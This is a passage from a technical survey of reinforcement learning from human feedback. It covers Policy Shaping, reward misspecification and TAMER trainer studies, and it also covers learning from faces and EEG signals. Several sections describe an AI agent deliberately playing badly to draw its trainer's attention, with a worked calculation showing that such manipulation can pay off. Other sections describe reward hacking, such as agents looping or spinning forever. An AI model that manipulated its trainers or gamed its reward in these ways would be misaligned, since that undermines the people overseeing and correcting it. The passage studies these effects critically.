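Advise had the highest score in six of the eight cases and never did noticeable harm. Control sharing, which had done well for Knox and Stone, did worst in all eight. Griffith and colleagues point out that it follows either the trainer or the agent's own policy at any moment, so it can't combine information from both. It did especially badly in some of the cases with imperfect labels, because its settings gave the trainer too much influence. Reward shaping again led to positive circuits. In Frogger, a label worth more than 1 point could trap the agent in an endless loop, and in Pac-Man the agent went back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost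 came.

The comparison favours Advise because it was given the trainer's true reliability, while the other methods still used settings the researchers had tuned for perfect labels. When the researchers varied how many points a label was worth, action biasing did best with large values for fairly reliable labels and small values for unreliable ones, so some of the harm in the table comes from poor settings. The researchers reply that a designer would have to find new settings for every task. In a larger Frogger game with 33,360 states, the old settings made the other three methods almost useless, while Advise still helped.

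A designer has to estimate C. With labels that were 80% correct, an estimate of 0.55 left Advise little better than learning without a trainer. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warned that overconfidence could lead to a poor policy when labels are rare.

The assumption of independent errors is harder to defend. At C = 0.8, the formula gives an action with five approvals a 99.9% chance of being right, but a trainer who misunderstands the game may make the same mistake all five times. The formula also assumes that a label means the same thing throughout training. If a trainer praises a mediocre action early on and punishes it later, as the COACH model predicts, the labels cancel out and Advise treats the action as if it had received no feedback.

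### Labels from real people

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues collected labels from 26 volunteers. Each watched recordings of Pac-Man games on two boards and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after every move to give them time. An agent then played 1,000 games using Q-learning and the finished set of labels, with C set to 0.7. A simulated trainer also labelled the same recordings, based on one winning policy.

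| Source of labels | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People, told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence would mean "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence would mean "bad" | 459 | 410 |

Cederborg and colleagues expected the simulated trainer to do best. It did worse than the human trainers because it marked an action as bad whenever its own policy would have chosen a different one, even if the action was part of another way to win. People accepted several good strategies, so Advise's assumption that each state has only one right action would have described them poorly. This experiment used the simpler formula, which judges each action separately.

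The volunteers stayed silent about 30% of the time. Counting their silence as approval improved learning, even for those who had been told it would count as criticism. This may be due more to the recordings than to the volunteers. The recorded play was much better than random, so an agent that received "good" for every recorded action also learned better than one that received "bad" for all of them.

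The experiment supports Policy Shaping's assumption about what people mean by a press, but the conditions were favourable. Reaction delay was not a problem, and the volunteers never saw the agent learn, so they couldn't lower their praise as it improved or get bored with it.

### Learning when to trust the trainer

All these methods depend on a number that sets the trainer's influence. According to Knox and Stone, a 2011 method by Sridharan set this number higher the more the trainer's model agreed with the agent's own values. But a good trainer disagrees most with an agent that has learned little, which is when the agent most needs the advice.

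Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, had the agent learn which of Knox and Stone's four methods to use. At the start of each episode it picks one, favouring those with a better record. After the episode, it updates the record, w, of every method:

w ← w + τ × share × (R − w)

Here R is the environment reward from the whole episode and τ is a learning rate. Methods that would probably have chosen the same actions get a larger share, so the agent also learns about methods it didn't use.

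Yu and colleagues found that Knox and Stone's ranking could reverse in cart pole with a simulated trainer. When guidance was right only about half the time, no better than chance with two actions, action biasing and control sharing did far worse than reward shaping and Q augmentation. Control sharing never settled on a policy. Reward shaping and Q augmentation also became vulnerable to wrong guidance when each piece of guidance was worth 100 points instead of 10. The advantage of influencing action choice therefore depends on the trainer usually being right.

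Ten volunteers then each trained agents five times, giving guidance on about 1% of steps. In Pac-Man, the agent that switched between methods did best, and the two methods that influence action choice beat the other two. In cart pole, none of the four methods was much better than Q-learning alone. People found the task hard to follow even after the researchers slowed it down. Guidance early in training helped more than the same amount spread out or given late.

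Another approach is to learn which labels to trust. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz use a neural network that infers the hidden true answer behind each label and applies what it learns to situations the trainer never labelled. In simulation, it did as well as or better than the methods they compared it with, on average over several settings.

A designer can also limit the trainer's control to the moments when it matters most. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a supervisor who lets a robot move freely on a grid but blocks any step into lava. When blocked, the robot stays where it is and receives a reward of −200, so it learns to avoid the step without ever falling in. The supervisor doesn't need to know how the robot learns or the exact value of each action. Suppose the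 supervisor's estimates of these values are never off by more than 5, and the supervisor blocks every action that looks more than 10 worse than the one that looks best. The best action is then never blocked, and any action that gets through is at most 20 worse than the best, although the losses from several such actions in a row can add up to more. In the paper's experiments, a program acted as the supervisor because using a person would have taken too long.

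### When the programmed reward is wrong

The methods so far rely on the environment reward in the long run. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) instead addresses the case where a programmer has left something out of the reward and a person can see the result. Its method, ITERS, trains an agent for a while and shows the person its highest-scoring runs. The person marks any stretch of bad behaviour and explains what was wrong with it, for instance by saying that the series of turns was the important part.

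ITERS then makes 10,000 variations of the marked stretch, keeping the important part and randomizing the rest. A neural network learns from these variations to predict how often the person would mark a given stretch of behaviour. In the next round of training, the agent loses reward in proportion to that prediction, so the penalty grows if the person marks the same fault again.

| Task | What the programmed reward left out | Average number of marked stretches |
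|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal on a grid | Any cost for turning on the spot | 3 |
| Driving on a motorway | Any cost for changing lanes | 123 |
| Managing stock | The cost of deliveries | 4 |

On the grid, the agent had lost a point for every step forward and nothing for turning, so it had learned to spin forever. ITERS eventually matched an agent trained on the correct reward in two of the three tasks. In the driving task, it eventually matched that agent's number of lane changes, but it needed more feedback because a car can change lanes too often in many different ways.

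A program simulated the human trainer in these experiments, marking behaviour by a fixed rule and always giving the right explanation. Gajcin and colleagues had to tune the penalty's strength by trial and error. On the grid, a weak penalty didn't correct the fault in time, while the strongest one slowed learning, possibly because it also punished good behaviour. A designer who doesn't know the correct reward would find it harder to tell which strength was right.

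### Where these methods stand in the 2026 classification

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi sort interactive methods by whether feedback changes the learner's reward, policy, exploration or value function. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, instead distinguishes four classes by what happens to the task's own reward.

| Class | What happens to the task reward | Example |
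|---|---|---|
| C1 | The method adds a changing bonus to it | Reward shaping with a shrinking β |
| C2 | A learned reward replaces it | TAMER |
| C3 | The method spreads it differently over time, or rescores behaviour against another goal | Dividing a score for a whole text among its words |
| C4 | It stays the same, and guidance enters elsewhere | Action biasing, control sharing and Policy Shaping |

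The theorems guaranteeing that a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged apply directly only to reward shaping (C1), and only if the bonus has the right form at every step. When the score Φ changes during learning, the bonus has to be γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s), using the new score for the state the agent reaches and the old one for the state it leaves. A trainer's predicted reward, βĤ(s, a), doesn't generally have that form, so reward shaping in TAMER+RL can be relied on to preserve the best policy only to the extent that β shrinks. Action biasing doesn't need the theorems because it leaves the environment's rewards unchanged, and once β reaches zero the agent is an ordinary learner with a better start.

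ITERS belongs to C1 by this definition because it adds a changing penalty to the programmed reward. A guarantee that the best policy stays the same would defeat its purpose, since the best policy under the original reward on the grid was to keep spinning.

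## Tetris studies of how trainers and agents change each other

Policy Shaping assumes that a trainer's reliability stays the same throughout training. In practice, trainers react to the agent as it learns from them, so each can change the other. Several studies with TAMER agents altered what trainers believed, how the agent played or what the screen showed, then measured how much feedback trainers gave and how well the agents learned. Trainers often gave more feedback without producing better agents.

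### Teaching and critiquing

In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) had undergraduates train TAMER agents to play Tetris. One group of 27 knew the agent was learning from their key presses. Another group of 30 believed they were critiquing a recording, but their agent was learning in the same way.

The researchers suspected that people who knew they were teaching would give much less feedback once the agent played reasonably well, leaving it with too few examples. Someone critiquing a recording would have no such reason to cut back. To measure learning, the researchers saved each agent's reward model every 80 placements and tested each saved model in 20 games without further training.

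Over 720 placements, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback, how that frequency changed over time, or how many lines their agents cleared. The researchers also calculated that no difference was more than four times as probable as the alternative, for both feedback frequency and final performance. Designers therefore seem to gain little by hiding from trainers that they are teaching.

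The wording of the instructions may matter more. In this experiment, the researchers told people to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move. In the next one, they told people to press a key if it felt necessary to reward or punish the agent, and people gave feedback less often. So how often trainers give feedback depends partly on what they think their job is.

### An agent that plays worse when feedback drops

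In the second experiment, Knox and colleagues tested whether an agent could get more feedback by playing badly whenever its trainer stopped giving it. They expected the extra feedback to help the agent learn.

The agent tracked how often the trainer had responded recently. After each placement, it updated two numbers:

a ← 0.2a + 1 if the trainer gave feedback, or 0.2a if not

b ← 0.2b + 1

The feedback frequency was a/b. If a trainer has responded to every placement for a while, a and b are both about 1.25 and the frequency is 1. Ignoring one placement lowers the frequency to 0.2, and ignoring another lowers it to 0.04. A single press then raises it to about 0.81, so the agent reacts almost immediately.

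The agent ranked all legal placements by predicted human reward, then picked one at random from five: the best, the second best, the one a quarter of the way down the ranking, the middle one and the worst. Bad placements generally became more likely as feedback became less frequent.

The experiment compared three groups:

- In the reactive group (30 people), the agent played worse when its own trainer gave less feedback.
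- In the yoked group (30 people), the agent followed the feedback record of someone in the reactive group, so its bad play did not depend on its own trainer.
- In the greedy group (19 people), the agent always chose the placement with the highest predicted reward, as TAMER normally does.

Greedy agents learned to play better than reactive agents (p = 0.015) and yoked agents (p = 0.024). Every agent used its best predicted placements in these tests, so the other two groups scored lower because they had learned less. Knox and colleagues give no standardized effect size. An average would hide how much the agents varied, since by the ninth test 23 of the 79 agents cleared at most one line per game and 47 cleared more than 100.

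The deliberate bad play did not clearly increase feedback either. Across all participants, feedback frequency did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers then looked only at trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than 10 lines, since a deliberate mistake hardly stands out if the agent's best moves are also poor. This left 16 people in the greedy group and 10 in each of the others. In this subset, reactive agents received more feedback than greedy ones, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

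The paper describes this as the first causal evidence that misbehaviour can increase a teacher's attention. That claim is too strong, because the researchers selected trainers by a result that the agent's behaviour had affected. If misbehaving agents are harder to train, only people who give a lot of feedback may get them past 10 lines. The successful trainers in that group would then give more feedback even if the misbehaviour had not changed how much feedback anyone gave.

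Knox and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why misbehaving agents learned less. The first is that feedback on bad placements may help an agent tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, but the agent needs to tell the best move from the second best. Such feedback may even do harm, because a weighted sum of board features can become less accurate for good moves as it is adjusted to fit bad ones. The second is that frustrated trainers gave worse feedback. To check, the researchers proposed replacing everyone's feedback with labels from one fixed function and seeing whether the difference in learning remained.

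### Showing trainers the agent's uncertainty and scores

An agent can also influence its trainer through a display, without playing badly. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) tested two bar graphs above the Tetris board. One showed how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. The other showed how uncertain the agent was about each placement. Participants trained their agents online as often as they liked for a week, and 51 of the 70 provided usable data.

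| Display | Trainers | Key presses compared with no display | Lines per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – | 926.5 |
| Past performance | 16 | 165% more (p = 0.03) | 1,241.8 (p = 0.27) |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 390% more (p = 0.02) | 645.1 (p = 0.24) |

Both displays increased the amount of feedback, but neither had a statistically significant effect on what the agents learned, as the 2013 paper reports. A longer article on the same experiment, *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015), states in its abstract that performance improved with the performance display but not with the uncertainty display. The averages fit that claim, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

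The extra feedback may have done little good because much of it came too late. Agents made nearly all their progress in the first 600 placements, while the longest training run lasted about 20,000. People who saw the uncertainty graph kept giving feedback long after their agents had stopped improving.

The graph also gave them a reason to press a key without judging the placement. It measured uncertainty by how different the current board was from the three most similar boards on which the agent had received feedback:

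U = 0.55d₁ + 0.3d₂ + 0.15d₃

Here d₁ is the distance to the most similar board, and d₂ and d₃ are the distances to the next two. If these are 10, 20 and 40, the uncertainty is 17.5. Once the trainer responds, the current board also counts as a board with feedback, so the distances become 0, 10 and 20 and the uncertainty falls to 6. The uncertainty falls by the same amount whether the trainer rewards or punishes the placement, and whether or not the trainer is right.

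Li and colleagues suspected that some trainers were pressing keys mainly to shrink the bar. To test this, they took the feedback from people who had seen no graph and added random rewards and punishments to some of the placements those people had ignored. When they did this for a quarter of the ignored placements, the agents performed about as well as those in the uncertainty group and had a similar average uncertainty. However, their uncertainty did not change over time in the same way, and a rate of one half matched the later pattern better. The simulation shows that careless presses could account for the lower scores, but the researchers tried several rates to find one that matched.

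They summarize the results with the management saying "you get what you measure". The effect on feedback fits the saying well, but the evidence that the displays changed learning is much weaker.

*Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2014) then added competition. In a study with 85 Facebook users, some trainers saw a leaderboard comparing their agent with those of their friends and everyone else using the app. Others also received notifications about their ranking. Both groups trained longer and gave more feedback than people without a leaderboard, and their agents had higher average scores. With notifications, the mean training time went up but the median went down, so a few persistent people probably account for much of the increase.

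The 2014 report found that notifications did not improve the agents beyond what the leaderboard had achieved. But *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2017), which also describes a study with 85 participants, reports in its abstract that notifications did. The abstract also considers performance under a scoring system that trainers could try to optimize, so the choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement.

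People who looked at the leaderboard more often had better agents, with correlations of about 0.7 in both groups. This doesn't show that looking at it helped, because people who train for longer have more chances to look.

### Why trainers give less feedback over time

People who trained TAMER agents to play Tetris gave less feedback after a few games, and researchers have proposed several explanations. These explanations lead to different predictions about when feedback should fall and what should happen if a well-trained agent starts to play badly.

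| Explanation | When feedback should fall | If a good agent gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue or boredom | As time passes, however well the agent plays | It stays low |
| Satisfaction | Once the agent plays well enough | It returns |
| Giving up | When the agent keeps failing | It may fall further |
| A standard that depends on current behaviour | As good moves become routine | It returns, and moves the trainer once punished may earn praise |

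People who saw the performance graph spent 220% more time training than people with no graph. Those without it had presumably stopped well before they were exhausted, so fatigue alone does not explain the results. They may have been bored, and a graph of past scores could make the job more interesting as well as raise the standard people aim for.

Comparing teaching with critiquing tests one form of satisfaction, in which trainers stop giving feedback because they think the agent has learned enough. People who believe they are critiquing a recording should not stop for that reason, yet the two groups behaved alike. Both groups may still have found competent play less worth commenting on, and this experiment can't distinguish that from a changing standard.

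Some trainers in the experiment with misbehaving agents may have given up. When Knox and colleagues excluded the trainers whose agents played badly, average feedback frequency rose in all three groups, so these trainers had been giving less feedback than the rest. They may have become discouraged, or their agents may have played badly because they received too little feedback. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by using scripted agents, some of which never improve whatever the trainer does.

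An agent that plays worse when feedback drops is the most direct test of the predictions in the last column. If trainers had given less feedback because they were satisfied or had come to expect good play, bad placements should have made them give more again. The reactive agents may have had this effect on successful trainers, but the evidence is too weak to rule out fatigue. Even a clear increase in feedback would not have shown whether trainers had been satisfied or had changed their standard. Distinguishing the two requires comparing feedback on the same action after different histories, as in the scripted dog experiment that led to COACH.

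### Whether trainers can tell that an agent has improved

A satisfied trainer may also be mistaken. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, 280 people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, the system chose a new policy that agreed with as many corrections as possible. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. A control group saw no comparison and had to accept every update.

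In the control group, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the board where people had given the corrections. Averaged over 18 boards, only 65% of updates improved the score. So an agent can get better in the situation the trainer is watching without getting better overall.

People compared the old and new policies on the board where they had given corrections, on a random board, or on a board chosen to make the difference in score as large as possible. The instructions warned everyone that updates could make the agent worse. Even so, when the new policy was not an improvement overall, people who saw the original board correctly kept the old policy only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who saw the board chosen for the largest difference.

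People who saw the original board nevertheless rated the demonstrations higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 compared with 4.55). A live trainer is often in a similar position, because the easiest way to check a correction is to see whether the agent repeats the mistake in the same place.

In this experiment, unlike in interactive shaping, participants showed the agent their preferred action instead of sending reward, and each update came from a small set of policies trained in advance. The system also needed the task's scoring function to find a high-contrast board. If a human trainer is used because nobody could write such a function, the designer would have to choose revealing situations another way, such as looking for those where the two policies act most differently.

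### Asking for feedback or waiting for it

A system can also deal with declining feedback by asking for it. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this with 44 people in a virtual-reality workshop. Participants sorted crates while a robot carried the crates to and from the workstation. They chose thumbs up or thumbs down to rate whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. For 21 people, the question appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other 23 opened the question whenever they wanted.

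| | System asked | User volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Average responses per person | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Average share of positive responses | 93% | 78% |

Asking people for feedback produced more of it, with no clear increase in mental effort. But volunteered feedback was more closely related than requested feedback to people's answers in a later questionnaire about how safe they had felt. The estimated difference was 1.0, with a 95% credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9. Volunteered feedback also seemed to follow how close the robot had come to hitting the person, though the evidence for this was weaker.

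This is probably because people who could choose when to respond did so when something bothered them. The automatic question came just after the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. A safety stop also prevented collisions, so participants could reasonably answer that the distance was sufficient even if the robot made them uneasy.

Coroiu and colleagues excluded four people who gave no feedback. Their silence could have meant that they felt safe, were too busy, or had forgotten the button. The robot did not learn from anyone's responses, so the experiment shows which ratings better reflected people's sense of safety, but not which would have trained a better robot. Anyone training a robot would have to weigh the more informative ratings against having only a little over half as many of them.

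### Could an agent learn to manage its trainer?

Reinforcement learning researchers usually use "exploration" to describe an agent taking an action it doesn't expect to be best. Knox and colleagues point out that an agent with a human trainer could also choose such an action to affect the trainer. They consider whether bad play might work as a message or as a punishment for inattention, but warn that an agent able to manipulate its trainer shouldn't necessarily do so. To save the trainer effort, an agent could instead ask for help only when it lacks confidence.

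The researchers wrote the rule that made the reactive agents play badly, and they designed the graphs and notifications, so none of these experiments shows an agent learning to manipulate anyone. A TAMER agent would be unlikely to learn to do so because it is myopic.

An agent that adds up future human reward could, in principle, have a reason to do this. Suppose a satisfied trainer has stopped responding, so good placements earn 0. A bad placement earns −1 but gets the trainer's attention, and the next three good placements earn +1 each. With γ = 0.9, the return from the bad placement is

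−1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 1.44

Playing well throughout gives a return of 0, so the agent does better by making a mistake whenever the trainer stops giving feedback. This would be a positive circuit that works by changing the trainer's attention. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward of −1 counts for the bad placement, so the agent has no reason to choose it.

To learn this strategy, an agent would have to try enough bad placements to discover the pattern, and its state would have to include some record of the trainer's recent responses so that it could tell when the strategy would work. The trainer would also have to keep rewarding the recovery. Kermitbot's trainers became more punitive when their robots had long horizons, and a similar reaction could remove the benefit of deliberate mistakes. The reactive Tetris agents provide little evidence that the strategy would work on real trainers,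 since their mistakes increased feedback only marginally, and only among the trainers who succeeded.

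## Learning from faces, gestures and brain signals

People react to what an agent does even when they aren't trying to teach it. They smile, frown or shake their heads, and their brains respond to a mistake within about half a second. This implicit feedback takes no extra effort and may continue after a trainer has stopped pressing keys. People who can't easily speak or move could also use brain signals to train an agent.

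An agent first has to work out what a reaction means. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) used a neural network to classify the trainer's facial expression as positive or negative feedback, so a misread expression could turn praise into punishment. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recorded the faces and key presses of 498 people and trained a model to predict the presses from the faces. It treated each prediction as an immediate judgement, as TAMER does, whereas the earlier face valuing method added up reward from expressions over time. All three projects asked people to teach with their faces, so the feedback still took some effort.

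### EMPATHIC

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) wanted reactions from people who weren't trying to teach. They recruited 17 people, mostly computer science students, to watch a simulated taxi drive around an 8-by-8 grid. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock or $5 for hitting a parked car. Participants started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions, and kept whatever they had at the end. They knew a camera was recording their reactions "for research purposes", but not that an agent would learn from them.

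The taxi didn't learn during these sessions. It switched at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, and sometimes changed its target on the way to surprise the person watching. Since the researchers knew the reward for every event, they could label the video of each reaction with the reward the person had just seen.

To check whether the videos contained useful information, the six authors tried to rank the three objects by reward from the participants' faces alone, with the objects hidden behind coloured shapes. They scored each ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse, and 0 on average for guessing. Their average was 0.21, and only one of them, who scored 0.57, did clearly better than chance.

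The researchers then trained a neural network on measurements of facial muscles and head movements. It estimated the probability of each possible reward (−5, −1 or +6) from a short stretch of video beginning at an event. The network received no information about the game, so they could apply it to other tasks.

The agent used these estimates to compare the six possible ways of assigning the three rewards to the three objects. It started with all six equally likely and updated each one after every event:

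new probability ∝ old probability × P(reward this assignment gives the object | face)

Suppose the taxi hits a parked car, and the network gives a 50% probability that the person is reacting to −5, 30% to −1 and 20% to +6. The probability of each of the two assignments that make a parked car worth −5 rises from 17% to 25%. If the taxi then picks up a passenger, and the network gives 50% to +6, 30% to −1 and 20% to −5, the probability of the correct assignment rises to 35%. The agent plans its route using the most likely assignment. Because it uses a face only as evidence about the person's goal, it doesn't gain reward simply by making someone smile.

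On sessions held back from training, the network ranked the objects better than chance (p = 0.002). Because of the pandemic, the researchers had to recruit ten friends at home for a live test. The friends weren't paid and hadn't practised driving the taxi. The taxi did better than a random policy with nine of them. With seven, it ended up assigning the highest probability to rewards that lead to the best behaviour, but with only three, it became confident that passengers were worth the most.

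Cui and colleagues also tested the network on another task, in which 14 of the original participants watched a robot arm sort objects. Participants earned $2 for each can the arm put in a recycling bin and lost $1 for each wrong object. The researchers used the network to estimate how positive people's faces were during eight arm movements, then averaged the estimates over each movement and everyone who saw it. Ranking the movements by these averages matched the actual earnings fairly well (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). So the network carried over to a new task, but with people from the original study and after averaging across many faces, whereas a robot in someone's home might have only one face to learn from.

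### What a face leaves out

Smiles were common in the taxi videos but were not strongly linked to either good or bad events. People smile from frustration as well as pleasure, so a system that always counts a smile as praise will sometimes reward the agent for crashing. Nods and frowns were more informative, and most often began about 1.5 seconds after the event. Reactions to losing $1 and losing $5 looked much alike.

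Cui and colleagues also tried to predict the advantage of each action from people's faces, which would have suited an algorithm such as COACH. Their network did no better than one that always predicted the average. They suspect this was because the advantage changes from one step to the next while the video hardly does, so faces may still carry information about advantages.

A reaction may also concern something other than the last action. In the taxi videos, reactions tended to start between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it, so some were probably anticipatory. Those participants had only the taxi to watch, but someone cooking beside a robot might frown at a message on their phone. The same event can also produce different reactions depending on what came before, and *REACT* (2024) found preliminary evidence that robots need to consider an interaction's history. COACH's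 developers had found a similar effect in deliberate feedback.

Sometimes people notice a mistake and don't show it. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) had 40 people each hold six conversations about recipes with a robot that sometimes interrupted, made irrelevant comments, or gave too much or too little information. After each of the 2,600 exchanges, participants used a button to report whether the robot had made a mistake, and 27% of the time they said it had. A model that analysed their faces predicted these reports barely better than chance, although it could recognize confusion in clips of exaggerated expressions. Human raters caught only about half of the deliberate mistakes. The button may have given participants less reason to show their annoyance, and they probably had less at stake than someone about to lose $5. Even so,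 an agent that treats a calm face as approval will miss many complaints.

Expressions also vary between people. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016) reports that participants smiled and nodded when a robot behaved correctly, and frowned and looked away when it didn't, but some were much more expressive than others and some gave conflicting signals. *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models* (2021) summarizes psychological evidence that people from different cultures make and interpret expressions differently. Cui and colleagues suggest training the network on the person who will use it, which may also protect groups poorly represented in the original data.

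### Error-related potentials

Brain signals don't depend on how expressive someone's face is. When a person sees an action they consider wrong, their brain's electrical activity changes in a characteristic way. This change is called an error-related potential, and electroencephalography (EEG) can detect it with electrodes on the scalp.

In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) used this signal to train a robot arm. Twelve volunteers watched the arm move one step at a time between 13 positions, towards a target that only they knew. On average, the difference between the brain's responses to wrong and correct moves had a positive peak about 300 milliseconds after the move began and a negative peak at about 500 milliseconds.

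A single response is hard to distinguish from the brain's other activity, so each volunteer first watched about 350 moves, 20% of them deliberately wrong. The researchers trained a classifier for each person on the brain signals recorded during these moves. It used the signal from eight electrodes between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds after each move, and was right about 74% of the time with the real arm.

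The arm received a reward of −1 when the classifier detected an error and +1 otherwise, and learned from these rewards by Q-learning with γ = 0.4. If the classifier is 74% accurate for both good and bad moves, a correct move earns 0.74 − 0.26 = +0.48 on average and a wrong one −0.48, so the rewards still favour correct moves even when the classifier makes frequent mistakes.

Starting from random behaviour, the arm reached its target an average of 12.75 times in 100 moves, compared with 2.32 times for an arm that kept moving at random. It did about as well (12.54) with targets that hadn't appeared during calibration, so the classifier had not simply learned to recognize certain directions of movement. By the end of these runs, the arm took about twice as many moves as necessary to reach a calibration target and about 1.5 times as many to reach a new one.

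Treating the signal as ordinary reward was fairly safe in this task. With perfect detection, moving towards the target earns +1 and moving away earns −1, so going back and forth returns 1 − 0.4 + 0.16 − … = 0.71, less than the 1.67 from always moving towards the target. The arm also started again elsewhere after reaching the target, so finishing didn't cut off future reward.

The volunteers still had to make an effort. Iturrate and colleagues told them to judge every move and to save blinks and eye movements for rest periods, and each experiment took about two and a half hours.

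### Brain signals compared with key presses

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, compared error-related potentials with deliberate labels. They asked online workers to press one key for each correct move in a maze and another for each wrong one. With 1.5 seconds between moves, the workers correctly labelled 74% of the good moves and 53% of the bad ones. With half a second between moves, these figures fell to 56% and 22%. The figures exclude workers who responded to fewer than half of the moves, and were lower with those workers included.

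Labels from EEG were more accurate, but they came from laboratory volunteers, who were probably more attentive than anonymous online workers. The agent in the EEG experiments moved every 1.5 seconds, so the comparison doesn't show that brain signals would work better at higher speeds.

Xu and colleagues then added feedback from five people's brain signals to a reward for solving the maze. Asking for a judgement on every move required about 2,070 judgements per person. They reduced this to about 510 by having each person watch 20 example games before the agent started training, then using the responses to learn an extra reward. The agent learned the maze 2.25 times as fast as it did without human feedback.

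Detection can be much more accurate than 75%. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017), seven people directed a real robot arm with hand gestures they chose themselves. The gestures were commands, and error-related potentials were the only feedback while people used the arm. Detection accuracy, averaged over wrong and correct actions, was 90%. It ranged from 73% to 98% across people, and for two of them the system detected only 50% and 57% of the robot's mistakes. The arm chose the right action 92% of the time, partly because it had already been trained on another person's gestures with perfect simulated feedback.

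The people who might benefit most may have weaker brain signals. The review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* describes a hand-movement system that detected errors with 68.8% accuracy in a control group and 64.2% in people with spinal cord injuries.

### How many detections are enough

Suppose 75% of detections are right, whether the action was good or bad, and errors are independent. If the action was equally likely to be good or bad before any detections, the formula from Policy Shaping gives a 75% probability that it was good when "good" detections outnumber "bad" ones by one, 90% when the difference is two, and 96% when it is three.

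An agent could therefore be at least 95% sure after three observations if they all agreed. If it kept watching until either answer led by three, it would need 5.6 observations on average. If it had to choose the number in advance and follow the majority, it would need nine.

Those numbers depend heavily on detection errors being independent, but some mistakes are consistently harder to detect than others. Xu and colleagues found that detection accuracy varied about twice as much among wrong moves as among correct ones. It averaged 77% when the agent moved to the wrong cell and 72% when it wrongly stayed in place. In a more extreme hypothetical case, detection is 95% accurate for half of all actions and 55% accurate for the rest. The overall accuracy is still 75%, but repetition helps much less with the difficult half.

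| Observations | Majority right, if accuracy is 75% for every action | Majority right, for an action with 55% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 55% |
| 3 | 84% | 57% |
| 5 | 90% | 59% |
| 7 | 93% | 61% |
| 9 | 95% | 62% |

If a good but surprising action regularly produced an error-related potential, each repetition would make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

False alarms also become a larger share of all alarms as the agent improves. If one action in five is wrong and detection is 75% accurate, an alarm is correct 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.20) = 43% of the time. If only one in twenty is wrong, this falls to 14%. A person giving feedback by keypress can stop, but a brain-signal classifier keeps producing false alarms, so the agent has to combine detections of the same action instead of changing its behaviour after each one.

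An agent may not need 95% confidence in every action. In a run of 100 moves, at most 11 different moves can occur nine times each, yet the arm in Iturrate and colleagues' experiment still learned useful routes. A mistake set it back only a few moves, and it could try again.

### Recorded signals and blood flow

Some recent work uses recorded brain signals instead of a live observer. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a simulated arm to move a can past obstacles. At each step, the arm received a reward of 1 minus the estimated probability of an error-related potential. It also received rewards for success and penalties for collisions. Late in training, it succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 54% for an arm with a carefully designed reward and 0% for one with only the success rewards and collision penalties.

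The brain signals came from an older experiment in which 12 people watched a different robot. Nobody watched this arm, so the experiment had to identify its mistakes without a person's judgement. The result suggests that an agent can learn from a reward as noisy as decoded EEG, but not that the arm learned what a person watching it would have wanted.

Another method, functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), shines infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood flow. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but the blood-flow response takes five to seven seconds. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot arm and two video-game agents. Their classifiers distinguished good from poor behaviour with an average F1 score of 67%, and three levels of performance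 with a score of 46%. F1 combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

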